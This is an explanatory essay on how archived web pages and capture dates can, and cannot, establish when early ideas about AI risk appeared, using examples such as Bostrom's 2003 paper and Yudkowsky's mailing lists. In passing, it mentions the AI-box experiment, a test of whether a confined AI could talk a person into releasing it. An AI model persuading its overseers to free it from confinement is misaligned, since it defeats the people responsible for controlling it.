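# Can archived web pages establish what was known about AI risk, and when?

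## What a web archive stores and what its dates mean

A web archive collects copies of web pages and records when it fetched each one. Pages on the live web change and disappear, so archived copies are often the only evidence of what a site contained ten or twenty-five years ago. In *Searching and Exploring the Archived Web with SolrWayback* (2026), Johnston recommends them to historians as sources for the 1990s onward. Patent lawyers use them to establish when an inventor first described an invention in public, according to *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025).

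People now also use the same copies to study the history of ideas about the dangers of AI. The date on a copy is the date on which a machine fetched the page. For example, an archive might hold a copy, dated 14 April 2001, of an old home page arguing that a sufficiently advanced AI could destroy humanity. A reader might conclude that people knew of the danger in 2001, or that the page's author had the idea before someone who published it in 2003. Either conclusion may well be true, but reaching it from the date takes several more steps.

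### How an archive makes a capture

The standard file format for web archives comes from the International Internet Preservation Consortium (IIPC), whose members include national libraries and the Internet Archive. As the IIPC explains in *The WARC Format 1.0*, archives gather pages with a crawler, a program that works through a list of addresses, saves the page at each one and adds any links it finds there to the list.

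The crawler fetches each address roughly as a browser does, by sending a request to the server, the computer that hosts the site. The server returns a status code (200 for success, 404 for "not found"), technical information called headers, and the content, which for a plain page is a file of text and formatting instructions. The archive saves this response with the address and the time. Each saved copy is called a capture, snapshot, or memento. An image on the page has its own address, so it needs its own capture.

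The WARC standard requires every record to carry a time, in Coordinated Universal Time, and defines it as "the instant that data capture for record creation began". The archive sets this time, so an author who types "March 1996" at the top of a page written in 2001 does not affect it. The standard also allows a digest, a short code calculated from the content, which lets a researcher check whether two captures hold the same bytes without reading both.

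Older captures include less information. In 1996 the Internet Archive began using an earlier format, ARC, which puts a one-line description before each server response and stores nothing about the request. WARC added the request. This matters a little for captures from around 2000, because a server can send different text depending on what a request reveals about the visitor, and historians usually have only the response.

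Not every capture contains a page. The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public service for viewing its captures, marks them as coloured dots on a calendar. The Internet Archive's *Using the Wayback Machine* explains the colours: blue for a successful response, green for a redirect to another address, orange for an error such as "not found", and red for a server failure. An orange dot on a date in 1999 shows that the crawler requested the page that day and did not get it.

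### The archives and their reach

The Internet Archive is a non-profit library in San Francisco. Brewster Kahle founded it in 1996 and opened the Wayback Machine to the public in 2001, as Senator Alex Padilla recounted in *Recognizing the Internet Archive's One-Trillionth Web Page* (2025). The collection passed one trillion web pages in October 2025, according to the Internet Archive's *One Trillion Web Pages Archived* (2025). Edwards (2026), who manages the Archive's infrastructure, puts the current rate at 800 million pages a day.

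Those figures are a poor guide to how well the archive covers the period that matters here. When it opened to the public in 2001, it held a little over 100 terabytes from a dozen crawls, according to the Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine General Information*. With only a dozen crawls in five years, the archive visited any one site few times and missed many pages.

Other archives include Archive.today, Harvard's Perma.cc, the Portuguese Arquivo, the Japanese Megalodon and the collections of national libraries such as the Library of Congress. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish archives that try to keep a page working, as the Wayback Machine does, from those that keep only its final appearance, as Archive.today does. The Wayback Machine is usually the only archive with a copy of a 1999 personal home page made at the time. Archive.today, for example, opened in 2012.

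### How replay rebuilds a page

When a reader opens a capture, the archive rebuilds the page in the reader's browser, a process called replay. The Wayback Machine puts the capture time in the address as fourteen digits giving the year, month, day, hour, minute and second. In the Internet Archive's own example, 20000229123340 means 12:33:40 on 29 February 2000. The Library of Congress describes the same scheme in *Tips on Searching the Web Archive*.

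The stored file still contains links to images, scripts and other pages at their original addresses. Before showing the page, the archive rewrites these links to lead to its own copies. Each part was captured separately, possibly on another day, so the parts of one page can have different dates. If the Wayback Machine lacks a linked file for the date shown, it supplies the copy nearest in date. If it has no copy, it may fetch the file from the live web. A reader who follows a link from a page captured in 2000 can therefore land on one captured in 2004 without noticing, unless they check the fourteen-digit timestamp again.

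The journalist Craig Silverman looked into this with Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director. Silverman opened a New York Times corporate page captured on 20 October 2021 and used the "About this capture" button, which lists the time of every component. The main photograph came from a capture made eight days before he looked, well over a year after the date at the top. As a general rule, he says, the body text of a typical page is less exposed to this problem because it sits in the main file. That helps in disputes about wording, but less so for sites from the late 1990s that used frames, which put the text and the surrounding page in separate files, each with its own capture. Archivists say a page has temporal coherence only when all its parts existed together on the date shown.

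### Four dates

Archivists have an exact definition of what a capture should preserve. *Memento* (Van de Sompel, Balakireva and colleagues, 2009) defines a memento of an address at time *t* as a stored resource whose content, from its creation onward, is the same as what the address gave at *t*. Under the *HTTP Framework for Time-Based Access to Resource States* (Van de Sompel, Nelson and Sanderson, 2013), the archive's server sends *t* with the copy, and by doing so the archive promises that the copy will not change.

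The definition covers only the instant *t*, so it leaves open how long the page looked that way before and after. Some systems can supply that interval. Wikipedia's software logs each edit, so it can show, to the minute, when a version appeared and when it was replaced. Crawler-driven archives cannot do so reliably, as Van de Sompel and colleagues point out, because the crawler records the page only when it visits.

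Four dates are worth distinguishing for an archived page. The writing date is when the author wrote the text. The publication date is when the text first became available at a public address. The capture date is when the archive fetched the page. The printed date is whatever date appears on the page.

The Internet Archive's citation advice, which it obtained from the Modern Language Association, uses R. C. McDonald's article "Basic Canary Care" as an example. The article is dated 12 September 2004, the Wayback Machine captured it on 9 October 2004, and the person citing it read it on 18 December 2006. The citation doesn't show when McDonald wrote the article, and the only evidence of when it was published is the date the site gave. The Association added that if a page has no date of its own, a writer may use the closest date in the Wayback Machine. This is sensible for a bibliography but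 can mislead historians, because a page that went online in 1997 and was first captured in 2001 can then be cited as a work of 2001.

Three of the dates come in a fixed order:

writing date ≤ publication date ≤ capture date

A sound capture therefore proves that the text was online by the capture date, but not that it was new then. If the archive first captured one person's page in January 2001 and a rival's in March, that order doesn't show who published first, because it may reflect only the crawler's route. An earlier capture of the same address without the passage would help by showing that the passage first appeared between the two dates.

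The date printed on a page can fall anywhere in that order. An author can type any date, revise the text without changing the date, or use a script that prints today's date for every visitor. The printed date can sometimes be checked against the "Last-Modified" header, which many servers send to show when the file last changed. The Wayback Machine keeps this among the original headers, as http.dev's *Memento-Datetime* documents. If a capture from 2001 has a Last-Modified date in 1998, that is fair evidence that the whole text goes back to 1998, but it is not conclusive, because the header depends on the server's clock and on how the owner moved files.

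### The people and places

Most of the examples that follow come from a small group of people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, began publishing online as a teenager in the 1990s. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to speed up the creation of superhuman AI. He came to see the risks only afterwards, and the institute then turned to making such AI safe. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide readership. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote about superintelligent machines from the early 2000s and argued with Yudkowsky over how to make them safe.

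Much of the discussion took place on two public mailing lists. The Extropians list, which began in 1991, served a movement that hoped to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. Both Yudkowsky and Bostrom posted there. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded SL4, short for "shock level four", the top of his scale for how startling people find a future technology. The Internet Archive collects public message boards but not private email, so a post to either list reaches the Wayback Machine only if somebody put the list's messages on the web. The web copy's publication date and the capture date can both be years later than the sending date in the post's header.

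### Five premises

Suppose that a home page contains a warning about AI, that its printed date is 1998, and that the Wayback Machine captured it in 2001. A historian claims on this basis that Bostrom, or Hibbard, knew of the danger in 1998. The claim depends on five premises:

1. The capture time is right.
2. Replay shows what the server sent at that time.
3. Nobody has altered the text since the date claimed for it.
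4. The public could read the page, and did.
5. The person in question understood it and believed it.

If the historian is 90 percent sure of each of the five premises, and they are independent, the probability that all five hold is only 59 percent (0.9 to the fifth power). If any premise fails, the page is not evidence that the person knew of the idea, though he may still have met it elsewhere.

Some of these premises are much more secure than others. The archive's own records support the capture time, and the case for accurate replay is nearly as good for plain text, leaving aside deliberate attacks on archives. The claim about alteration is weaker, because the historian wants to know what the page said in 1998 and the crawler captured it in 2001. Apart from people's memories, only the author's printed date, a Last-Modified header or a copy held by someone else can provide evidence about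 the three years between. As of 2013, the Internet Archive's policy for litigants ranked the person who posted a page as the best source on its contents and a person who had seen it at the time as second best. But in a dispute over priority, the person who posted the page is often a party, and the memories are now more than twenty years old.

A capture is decent evidence that the public could read a page, since the Internet Archive does not collect password-protected pages. It is poor evidence that anyone did read it, because the crawler needed only a link to the page or an entry on a list, and the link may have been on the author's own site.

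Evidence that someone understood or believed a page has to come from that person, in the form of a reply on a mailing list, a quotation, a citation, or an argument that makes sense only as an answer to the page. An archive may hold those documents too, but each needs its own date.

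## Dating a page from its captures

A historian can date a text more closely with several captures of the same address than with one. The date bracket runs from the last capture without the text to the first capture with it.

The first capture with the text sets a firm latest date for when it was written, but the last capture without it proves only that the text was not at that address when the crawler visited. The author may already have finished it, emailed it to friends, posted it to a mailing list or put it elsewhere on the same site.

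For some addresses, the first capture already contains the text, so the captures can't show the earliest date it could have appeared. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of a large collection of web images for training AI models, searched the Internet Archive for the earliest capture of each of one million sampled image addresses. It found a date for 22.7 percent of them and correctly treated that date as the latest the page could have been created.

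### How long a page waits for the crawler

The lag between publication and first capture depends on how often the archive visits, and a simple model gives a rough idea of its size. Suppose that captures of an address come at random, independently of one another and of anything the author does, at an average rate of *r* a year. The probability that a new text waits longer than *t* years for its first capture is then

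P(wait > *t*) = e^(−*rt*)

and the mean wait is 1/*r*. Three captures a year give a mean wait of four months. The median is a little under three months, because a few very long waits pull up the mean, and about 5 percent of texts wait more than a year.

The bracket includes both the wait and the time back to the previous capture, which averages another four months, so the mean bracket is 2/*r*, or eight months. This is twice the average gap between captures because a new text is more likely to appear during a long gap than a short one. Under the model, the text is equally likely to have appeared on any day in the bracket, so the midpoint is the best single guess.

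An archive with a strict timetable would do better. With captures exactly every four months, the mean wait would be two months and no bracket could exceed four. The Internet Archive had no such timetable in its early years. Its dozen crawls between 1996 and 2001 averaged about 2.4 a year, so the mean wait would have been about five months even for a page that every crawl reached.

The model also applies to two rivals whose pages the archive first captured in January and March 2001. Suppose that neither address has an earlier capture, that the archive visits each three times a year, and that nothing else bears on the dates. The probability that the January page came first is then 1 − ½e^(−*rd*), where *r* is the number of visits a year and *d* is the gap between the two captures in years. The two-month gap gives about 70 percent, which is better than the 50 percent expected without the captures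 but only weak support for a claim to priority. A gap of a full year would give 97.5 percent.

Real captures are less random than this. Capture rates vary widely between pages. *Evaluating Sliding and Sticky Target Policies by Measuring Temporal Drift* (Ainsworth and Nelson, 2013) cites earlier measurements in which only 14.6 to 31.3 percent of addresses had more than one capture a month, and popular pages were captured more often. Captures also come in batches. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) describes a script that sends the pages of a school's website to the Wayback Machine. Each run lasts just under four hours and saves about a third of the site, which would take ten to twelve hours to save in full. The author shuffles the list before every run so that the script doesn't save the same early pages each time. The order of captures within a run therefore carries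 no information about the pages.

Publishing a page can trigger its capture. If a crawler often visits a page that links to the new one, it may save the new page within a day, far sooner than the model predicts. The first capture can also come late, when people start arguing about an old page and one of them saves it. The capture date then reflects the argument, perhaps years after the page was published.

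### The week in which Bostrom's paper appeared

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) is a six-page conference paper on machines far more intelligent than people. One of its examples is a superintelligence that turns the earth into paperclip factories, so its date matters in the dispute over who came up with that example.

The Wayback Machine reportedly holds a capture of Bostrom's home page from 29 July 2003 that does not list the paper and one from 5 August that does, which gives a seven-day bracket for the listing. Its first capture of the paper's own page reportedly dates from 6 August, which is consistent with a crawler following the new link. Under the model, a bracket this narrow would occur in only about one in 600 cases if the archive captured the home page three times a year, so it was evidently visiting much more often in the summer of 2003.

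Anyone checking such a bracket should first confirm that the capture on screen is the one they requested. Typing "id_" directly after the fourteen-digit timestamp in the address makes the Wayback Machine return the file as it came from the server, without rewritten links. Weigle, Nelson and colleagues (2023) used this option in *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* to examine more than a thousand old CNN pages. Searching the raw file of Bostrom's page for the title of the paper in question would show whether the page listed it.

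A second lower end comes from outside the Wayback Machine, in a stray copy of *Nick Bostrom's home page* on a server at lifeboat.com. In its news column, Bostrom remarks in an entry dated 10 March 2003 that he has just turned thirty. The copy itself is undated, but he must have written this version, which does not list the paper, on or after that day. This gives a bracket of 148 days up to 5 August. It is much wider but would still hold if the July capture turned out to be faulty.

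The stray copy also shows that a paper's absence from a list proves little. Bostrom headed the list "Selected writings", so he did not claim it was complete. He linked to a draft named "Ethics for Intelligent Machines: A Proposal", in three file formats, among the working papers he called "half-baked". The title alone does not show whether that draft shares any text with the conference paper. If it does, part of the conference paper was public months before the seven days began.

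The seven days date only the public listing. Bostrom wrote the paper for a conference that reportedly ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003, and conference organisers usually want papers weeks or months ahead. He may also have sent drafts to colleagues, which no public archive would hold. The text gives a rough earliest date, because it cites Yudkowsky's web page on the AI-box experiment, a test of whether a confined AI could talk a person into releasing it, and Bostrom dates that page to 2002. So he finished the paper some time between 2002 and the summer of 2003, and the captures cannot narrow that range.

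### Other marks of date

A historian can often use other evidence to narrow the range of dates that captures give. It matters who or what set each date mark, because that person or machine could have got it wrong.

| Mark | Who sets it | What it dates when it works |
|---|---|---|
| Capture date | The archive | A moment at which the text was online |
| Last-Modified header | The site's own server | The last change to the file |
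| Date line of an email | The sender's computer | The sending |
| Received lines of an email | Each mail server on the route | Arrival at that server |
| Printed date | The author or publisher | Whatever the author or publisher chooses |
| Link or citation from another page | Another author | A time by which the address existed |
| arXiv version date | arXiv, a public server for research papers | The submission of that version |

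The Last-Modified header can shorten a bracket by years. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2014) reproduces the headers of a New York University page archived on 5 March 2008. The server gave 3 December 2002 as the date of the last change. If the server was right, the file had not changed for more than five years when it was archived.

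They treat the header as generally reliable, based on a 2004 study by Lars Clausen. It can be wrong when a server sends the current time with every response or when a file changes but the header stays the same, though they call both cases rare. Much more often, the server leaves the header out. Sites that build each page afresh for each visitor usually do this, and they give CNN's home page in 2008 as an example. Most early essays on AI were plain files on personal sites, the kind of page most likely to have a usable header.

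Dates from those years can also be malformed. Ainsworth and colleagues list the faults their software had to repair. After 1999, some programs wrote the year as one digit ("3" for 2003) and others as three ("102" for 2002). Servers before 2000 often gave local time instead of Greenwich time. Some dates gave the month in French, and many lacked leading zeros. A person can usually work out what such a date means, but software that discards dates it cannot parse will lose some of the record from the years when the mailing lists were busiest.

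Mail headers matter most for the Extropians list and SL4. The sender's computer writes the Date line, so the date will be wrong if the clock is wrong or the sender has changed it. Each server that passes the message on adds a Received line with its own time, which the sender does not control. Web copies of old lists commonly omit the Received lines and show only the sender, subject and date, so the date has to be checked against other messages on the list. If somebody else quoted the message in a reply on 3 May, it existed by then, whatever its own Date line shows. Forging the message later would have meant forging the reply as well.

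Printed dates are sometimes wrong through carelessness. The Future of Humanity Institute's publications page gives 2003 as the year of Bostrom's paper in the anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, which came out in 2009, presumably because someone carried over the year the paper first appeared. Bostrom dates Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* to 2003 in his reference list, though Yudkowsky's institute published it in 2001. On newer sites the printed date often sits in metadata, fields in the page's code that software can read. *ReGKG-2025* (2026), a project that used archived pages to fill a gap of about seventeen days in a database of world news, took each article's publication date from those fields and stored the capture date separately. The publisher's software writes the fields, so they can be wrong as easily as a date in print.

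A link from someone else's page is useful because the linked page's author did not make it. If the linking page is reliably dated, the linked address existed by that date, though the link cannot show what text was there. Links inside a page help set its earliest possible date, since nobody can link to an address before it exists. An older PDF of Bostrom's paper links to singinst.org for *Creating Friendly AI*, while the current web version links to intelligence.org. The Singularity Institute moved to the new address around the time it was renamed in 2013, so someone edited the web version about ten years or more after the date people cite for it.

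arXiv stamps every version of a paper with the day of submission and keeps the old versions, so neither the author nor a reader can confuse them without being careless. People are careless all the same, and cite the date of the first version for text that came later. The paper by Ainsworth and colleagues is itself a case. They posted it in February 2014, and an intern then found copying errors in the second version. Six of its formulas are correct only from the third version onward. Anyone who dates one of those formulas to February 2014 may be dating a formula that was not yet there.

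### One label, many capture dates

The text discussed so far was in the page's main file, and the date above a replayed page applies only to that file. The page's other parts may have been captured much longer before or after that date than the New York Times photograph that Silverman traced.

Ainsworth and colleagues examined a weather forecast page that the Internet Archive captured on 9 December 2004. The page had 128 parts besides its main file. The archive captured the oldest of these 1.8 months before the main file and the newest 8.1 years after it, so a page labeled with one date contained captures spanning 8.3 years. The rain and cloud icons came from ten hours after the main file, and the satellite image next to them came from nine months after it. The archive had no capture of 34 parts.

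A spread of dates is not necessarily an error, because a logo that a company left unchanged for ten years looks the same whichever capture the archive uses. So they ask whether each part existed in its archived form when the archive captured the main file, and they sort the answers into five states.

| State | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| Prima facie coherent (it existed then) | The archive captured the part later, but its Last-Modified date is no later than the main file's capture; or the captures before and after are identical |
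| Possibly coherent | The archive captured the part earlier, and the part has a Last-Modified date |
| Probably violative (it probably did not exist then) | The part has no Last-Modified date, and the archive captured it at another time |
| Prima facie violative (it did not exist then) | The archive captured the part later, and its Last-Modified date is also later than the main file's capture |
| Undefined | The archive has no usable capture of the part |

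An archived page captured in 2004 may include an image captured in 2006. If the image's server reported that the image last changed in 2003, the image was already there in 2004 and the two belong together. If the server reported 2005, the image changed after the page was captured, and the reader is looking at a page that never existed. The time between captures is therefore a poor guide by itself, because an image captured years after the page can still match it, while one captured seconds later may not.

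The rule about identical captures is the most lenient of the tests, since it overrides a conflicting Last-Modified date. It assumes that nobody changed the file and then changed it back between the two captures, which is a safe assumption for a logo but much less so for the front page of a news site. A page with no embedded parts passes automatically, which matters most for early essays and mailing lists.

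*Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015) measured how often whole archived pages are temporally coherent. The study assembled pages under two rules for choosing among the captures of each part, first from a single archive and then from several. At most 38.7 percent of the pages were coherent, and at most 17.9 percent were both coherent and complete, with no part missing. Using several archives raised mean completeness by 3.1 to 4.1 percent but lowered coherence, presumably because some of the extra parts came from the wrong dates.

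These figures are alarming for anyone who wants to know how a page looked, but much less so for someone who wants to know what it said, because one stray banner advertisement is enough to make a page fail. The study counts pages, not words, so it does not show that four in five archived texts are unreliable.

A wiki could in principle avoid the problem, because it stores every version of every part. *Bringing Web Time Travel to MediaWiki* (2014) found that MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, did not avoid it. It showed old versions of an article with the current images, scripts and style sheets, so the text dated from the stated minute but the images could be ten years newer.

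### When the words come from another date

The risk of misdating a page is greater when its text isn't in the main file. Many sites now use client-side rendering, in which the browser receives a nearly empty page with a script that fetches the text from other addresses and assembles it. The Internet Archive's usual crawler, Heritrix, saves files without running scripts, so it can store the nearly empty page and miss the text. Replay then uses the captures of the missing files that are nearest in date.

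Weigle and colleagues studied the effect on CNN's home page, which began to load most of its content this way on 24 April 2015. The archive kept capturing the main page many times a day, but until 21 July 2016 it seldom captured the files that held the stories. Their counts for that period add up to 14,902 of 17,805 captures, or 84 percent, that replay with second-level stories more than two days older or newer than the capture. The error peaked at 90 days on 8 October 2015. Captures from just before that day show stories from 10 July 2015, and those from just after it show stories from 6 January 2016.

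The main headline could also be wrong. The archive first captured the file containing it on 29 July 2016, in the week of the Democratic convention, so any earlier page that needed the file showed that day's headline, "Fear is not strength". The researchers found this headline in 45 of a sample of 600 captures from September 2015 to July 2016. CNN prints no date on its home page, so nothing on the screen reveals the mistake.

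After July 2016 the archive captured the story files regularly, and only 526 of 154,917 captures, about 0.3 percent, were still more than two days out. Capturing the files more often largely solved the problem, but only in collections that did so. The US National Library of Medicine's collection of archived pages on global health has copies of CNN's home page from 2015 onward, but its first capture of a story file dates from June 2020.

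The "About this capture" button that Silverman used does not help here. Weigle and colleagues found that its list leaves out JSON files, the data format CNN began using to send its stories. Crawlers that run a real browser, such as those used by Archive.today, Perma.cc and the Wayback Machine's "Save Page Now" service, are safer because they fetch every file at the same moment, but they are too slow for copying whole sites.

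Newer measurements suggest that archives still often miss the script-loaded parts of pages. *PixelConfig* (2026) compared the live versions of 1,000 popular sites and 1,000 health sites with their latest captures, looking for the Meta Pixel, tracking code that reports visits to Facebook's parent company. About 51 percent of the live installations on the popular sites were absent from the captures, as were about 40 percent of those on the health sites. In four cases the archive had saved only its own surrounding frame and none of the page. These figures don't measure how much text is lost, because trackers may be lost at a different rate from text and some sites may hide them from crawlers. But they show that a script-loaded item missing from a capture may still have been on the live page that day. This is a serious problem for date brackets, because the lower end of a bracket relies on the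 item's absence from a capture to show that it wasn't yet on the page.

Even a complete set of files may not replay as it first ran. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) notes that scripts can behave differently at replay because the browser differs from the one used at capture. Archives change as well. *Where Did the Web Archive Go?* (2021) reports on 16,627 captures from 17 archives, which the researchers replayed 39 times over fourteen months. The same capture did not always give the same result, and at times none of an archive's captures in the sample were available, in some cases because the collection had moved to a new archive. A historian who relies on a page built by scripts should therefore save the raw files and a screenshot, and note the date of viewing.

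### How the date drifts from link to link

Following links in an archived page can also lead a reader to a different date, because each link opens the capture of the next page closest in date to the capture being viewed. These differences can add up over several clicks.

Ainsworth and Nelson give an example from their own university, Old Dominion. A reader opens the computer science home page as captured on 14 May 2005 and clicks through to the College of Sciences page, captured on 22 April. The reader then clicks back to computer science and gets a different version of the starting page, captured on 31 March. The date has moved by 44 days, though the reader never chose a new one.

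In January 2013, a program attempted 200,000 random walks through the Internet Archive, following up to 50 links each time. The test compared the Wayback Machine's method, in which the target date moves as the reader follows links, with one that keeps the reader's original date fixed, which a browser add-on could do. With a fixed date, the average error stayed below 30 days however long the walk. With a moving date, it grew with the number of links and the number of different sites. Between the paper's two ways of counting, either 3.6 or 4.6 percent of steps ended more than a year from the target date, and a few pages were more than five years out.

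Random clicking only roughly approximates research. The average walk ended after about four links, while a historian may spend an afternoon on one site. Anyone who wants a particular essay can avoid the drift by entering the essay's address and choosing from the calendar of captures.

### Which sources on AI risk are exposed

Most of the early material avoids the worst of this problem. Home pages and essays from 1996 to 2006 were mostly plain HTML with the words in the main file, so the capture date on the label applies to the text. Missing pictures don't matter when the question is about wording. Sites with frames are the exception because they keep the essay in a separate file, and the historian needs that file's capture date. A PDF paper is a single file, so all of it has the same capture date.

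List mail is even less prone to coherence problems, because a web copy of an Extropians or SL4 post is usually one short page of text with nothing else to load. But the archive may have captured an index of messages before later posts arrived, so a post missing from the index may be newer than the capture. The sending date is still the weak point of list mail.

Recent sources are much more prone to this problem. Some companies build their sites with scripts, so an archived page of an AI developer's safety commitments may include a paragraph from another month, even though the capture date is genuine. This matters to anyone trying to show that a company dropped a promise between two dates. Claims of that kind based on CNN's archived pages would have been wrong for over a year. Forum threads have a similar weakness when comments load separately from the post.

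In most of these cases, the historian can find the right date by searching the raw main file for the sentence in question. If the sentence is there, the date on the label applies to it. If not, another file supplied it, and that file's capture date is the one to cite.

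## What it means when no capture exists

All of these methods need at least one capture, and the Wayback Machine has none for many old addresses. A missing capture does not prove that the page never existed, just as a historian's failure to find an earlier example in an archive does not prove that there was none. How far the absence falls short of proof depends on why the capture is missing.

### Four reasons for a gap

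The first possibility is the one people tend to assume, that nobody had put a page at that address.

A missing capture may also mean that the page was online but no crawler reached it. Crawlers could miss an essay for as long as it was online if no other page linked to it. Each archive also has its own rules about what to collect. *Profiling Web Archive Coverage for Top-Level Domain and Content Language* (2013) concludes that there is no way to determine what the archives planned to collect or did collect.

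The site's owner may have kept the archive from capturing the page, or had it remove existing captures. The usual tool is robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should not visit. Crawlers can ignore this file, so some owners also block their requests.

Finally, the archive may hold a capture that it does not show. The Wayback Machine finds captures through an index that matches each address and time to a place in the stored files. If a capture is not in the index yet, the reader sees the same empty calendar as if the crawler had never visited the page.

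The Wayback Machine sometimes helps to tell these cases apart. It displays "This URL has been excluded" for a site that the Archive has withdrawn, so the reader knows that someone decided to exclude it. An orange dot on the calendar marks a failed request and is better evidence of absence than a blank. But the crawler must have got the address from somewhere, so the page may have existed earlier and disappeared before the crawler arrived.

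### How much the archives hold

Estimates of the share of web addresses with at least one capture range from 16 to 96 percent. Much of the spread comes from how each study chose its addresses.

Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues (2012), in *How Much of the Web Is Archived?*, sampled addresses from DMOZ, a web directory edited by volunteers; Delicious, a bookmark-sharing site; Bitly, a link shortener; and search engine indexes. They then looked for copies in the public archives. Depending on the source, between 35 and 90 percent of the addresses had at least one copy, and between 8 and 63 percent had more than ten. They warn that each source has its own bias. Crawlers are more likely to find pages that people recommend, so the DMOZ and Delicious samples probably overstate coverage. People shorten links to many short-lived pages, so the Bitly sample probably understates it. The 2013 paper on archive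 profiles cites a lower range, 16 to 79 percent.

A larger and newer figure uses data from a study of link rot, the gradual loss of working web addresses. The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, published the study in 2024 and shared its data with the Internet Archive, which looked up the 5.4 million addresses in the Wayback Machine. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* reports that about 72 percent had captures. Of the whole sample, 56 percent were archived and still live, and 16 percent were archived but dead. Another 18 percent were live but had no capture, and the remaining tenth were neither live nor archived.

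Pew drew its addresses from the references in Wikipedia articles and from Common Crawl, a non-profit project that crawls the web and gives away the results. These sources push the 72 percent figure up. If one crawler has found a page, another can too, and the Wayback Machine has taken in recent Common Crawl data, so for the last three years of the sample the test comes close to checking Common Crawl against itself. The Archive did not look in other web archives, which pushes the figure down a little. It also relied on status codes, so it could not spot error pages that a server had labelled as successes.

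A historian needs to know what share of dead pages the archive holds, rather than the overall figure, because a live page can be found without an archive. Dead pages made up 26 percent of the sample, and the archive had 62 percent of them, or 16 percent of the sample. Older pages did worse. Among Pew's general web pages from 2013, 38 percent were dead ten years later, and the Wayback Machine had only about 38 percent of the dead ones. Pages from 1998 may have done worse still, since the archive crawled much less often then, but these samples give no figure for them.

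The highest estimate comes from a sample that was likely to favor archived pages. The Archive collected about 88,000 outside links from New York Times pages of 2013 and found captures for 96 percent of them. But it took the Times pages from the Wayback Machine, and a crawler that saves a page tends to go on to the pages it links to. The Archive advises treating the figure with caution. Researchers at Old Dominion University sampled 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine's own index, so every address had a capture. Their study can therefore measure how fast pages die (about 65 percent were dead by 2023) but not how many the archive missed.

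### From coverage to probability

Bayes' rule turns a coverage figure into a judgement about a missing page. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks in the archive, that the page existed, and let *c* be the probability that the archive would show a capture if it did. If the page never existed there can be no capture, leaving aside sites that show crawlers false content. Then

P(existed, given no capture) = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)]

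An empty search multiplies the odds that the page existed by 1 − *c*. The results below assume the odds were even before the search.

| Coverage (*c*) | Where the figure comes from | Probability that the page existed after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | Links from New York Times pages of 2013 | 4% |
| 72% | All of Pew's sample | 22% |
| 62% | Dead pages in Pew's sample | 28% |
| 38% | Dead general pages from 2013 | 38% |
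| 35% | The lowest of the four samples in Ainsworth and colleagues (2012) | 39% |
| 16% | The lowest estimate that the 2013 paper cites | 46% |

An empty search always lowers the probability that a page existed. But at the coverage a historian can expect for old dead pages, it lowers a 50 percent probability only to about 40 percent, which is hardly enough to settle a dispute over priority.

The starting probability matters just as much. Suppose somebody claims, with no other evidence, to have published an argument in 1999, and a sceptic gives the claim a 10 percent chance of being true. With 72 percent coverage, an empty search lowers that to 3 percent. If the sceptic instead starts at 80 percent because a friend of the author clearly remembers reading the page, the same empty search lowers the probability to 53 percent.

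Other captures from the same site can give a better value of *c* than any survey. If the archive captured a personal site on the relevant day and saved every other file in the same folder, the chance that it would have missed one more file might be only 5 percent. Finding no capture would then lower a 50 percent chance that the file existed to about 5 percent. If the archive saved only the home page, the survey figures probably overstate the chance of a capture. A researcher who finds no capture should therefore check what else the archive saved from the site at that time.

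### Archived at all, or archived by a date

Disputes about priority depend on dates, and fewer pages were archived by a given date than were archived at all. The 72 percent figure includes pages captured in any year up to the Archive's check. An essay put online in 1997 but first captured in 2004 counts as archived, even though a search for captures from before 2001 would find nothing.

The model of random visits can show the size of the difference. Suppose the archive would eventually reach 72 percent of pages and visits those 2.4 times a year, the average rate of its early crawls. A page that had been online for one year by the date in question then has a 65 percent chance of a capture by that date (0.72 × 0.91). If the chance that the page existed was 50 percent before the search, an empty search lowers it to 26 percent. For a page online for only three months, the chance of a capture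 is 32 percent, and an empty search lowers the chance that it existed only to 40 percent. A missing capture is therefore weaker evidence about which of two authors published first when their dates are close together.

Short-lived pages are less likely to be captured, because the crawler has to visit before they disappear. Brewster Kahle used to estimate that the average web page lasted 40 to 100 days. At 2.4 visits a year, a page the crawler can reach has a 23 percent chance of being captured if it lasts 40 days and a 48 percent chance if it lasts 100. If an author posts a draft for comment and replaces it a month later, the archive will usually have only the later version.

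### The breakdown of 2025

More crawling has made such gaps less common since then, but they still occur. In *The Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet after a "breakdown" in archiving projects*, Deck and Tameez (2025) counted captures of 100 major news sites' homepages for Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism. The Wayback Machine showed 1.2 million captures between 1 January and 15 May 2025, or about 89 per homepage per day. Between 17 May and 1 October it showed 148,628, or about 11 per homepage per day. Nieman Lab found a similar fall for US federal government homepages, at a time when the Trump administration was taking down and rewriting official pages.

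An average of eleven captures a day would have been high in 1999, but some days still have none. The A.V. Club's *The Internet Archive has been archiving way less lately* reports that the Wayback Machine had no capture of Oregon Public Broadcasting's homepage from the day President Trump ordered the National Guard to Portland.

Mark Graham gave Nieman Lab two explanations. Some archiving projects had broken down in May, which affected homepages but not the separate processes that save individual articles. The Archive had also not yet built the indexes for some of what it had collected after 16 May, which he put down to "resource allocation". Nobody can now capture a homepage as it stood the previous June, but a capture that is only waiting for its index will appear in time.

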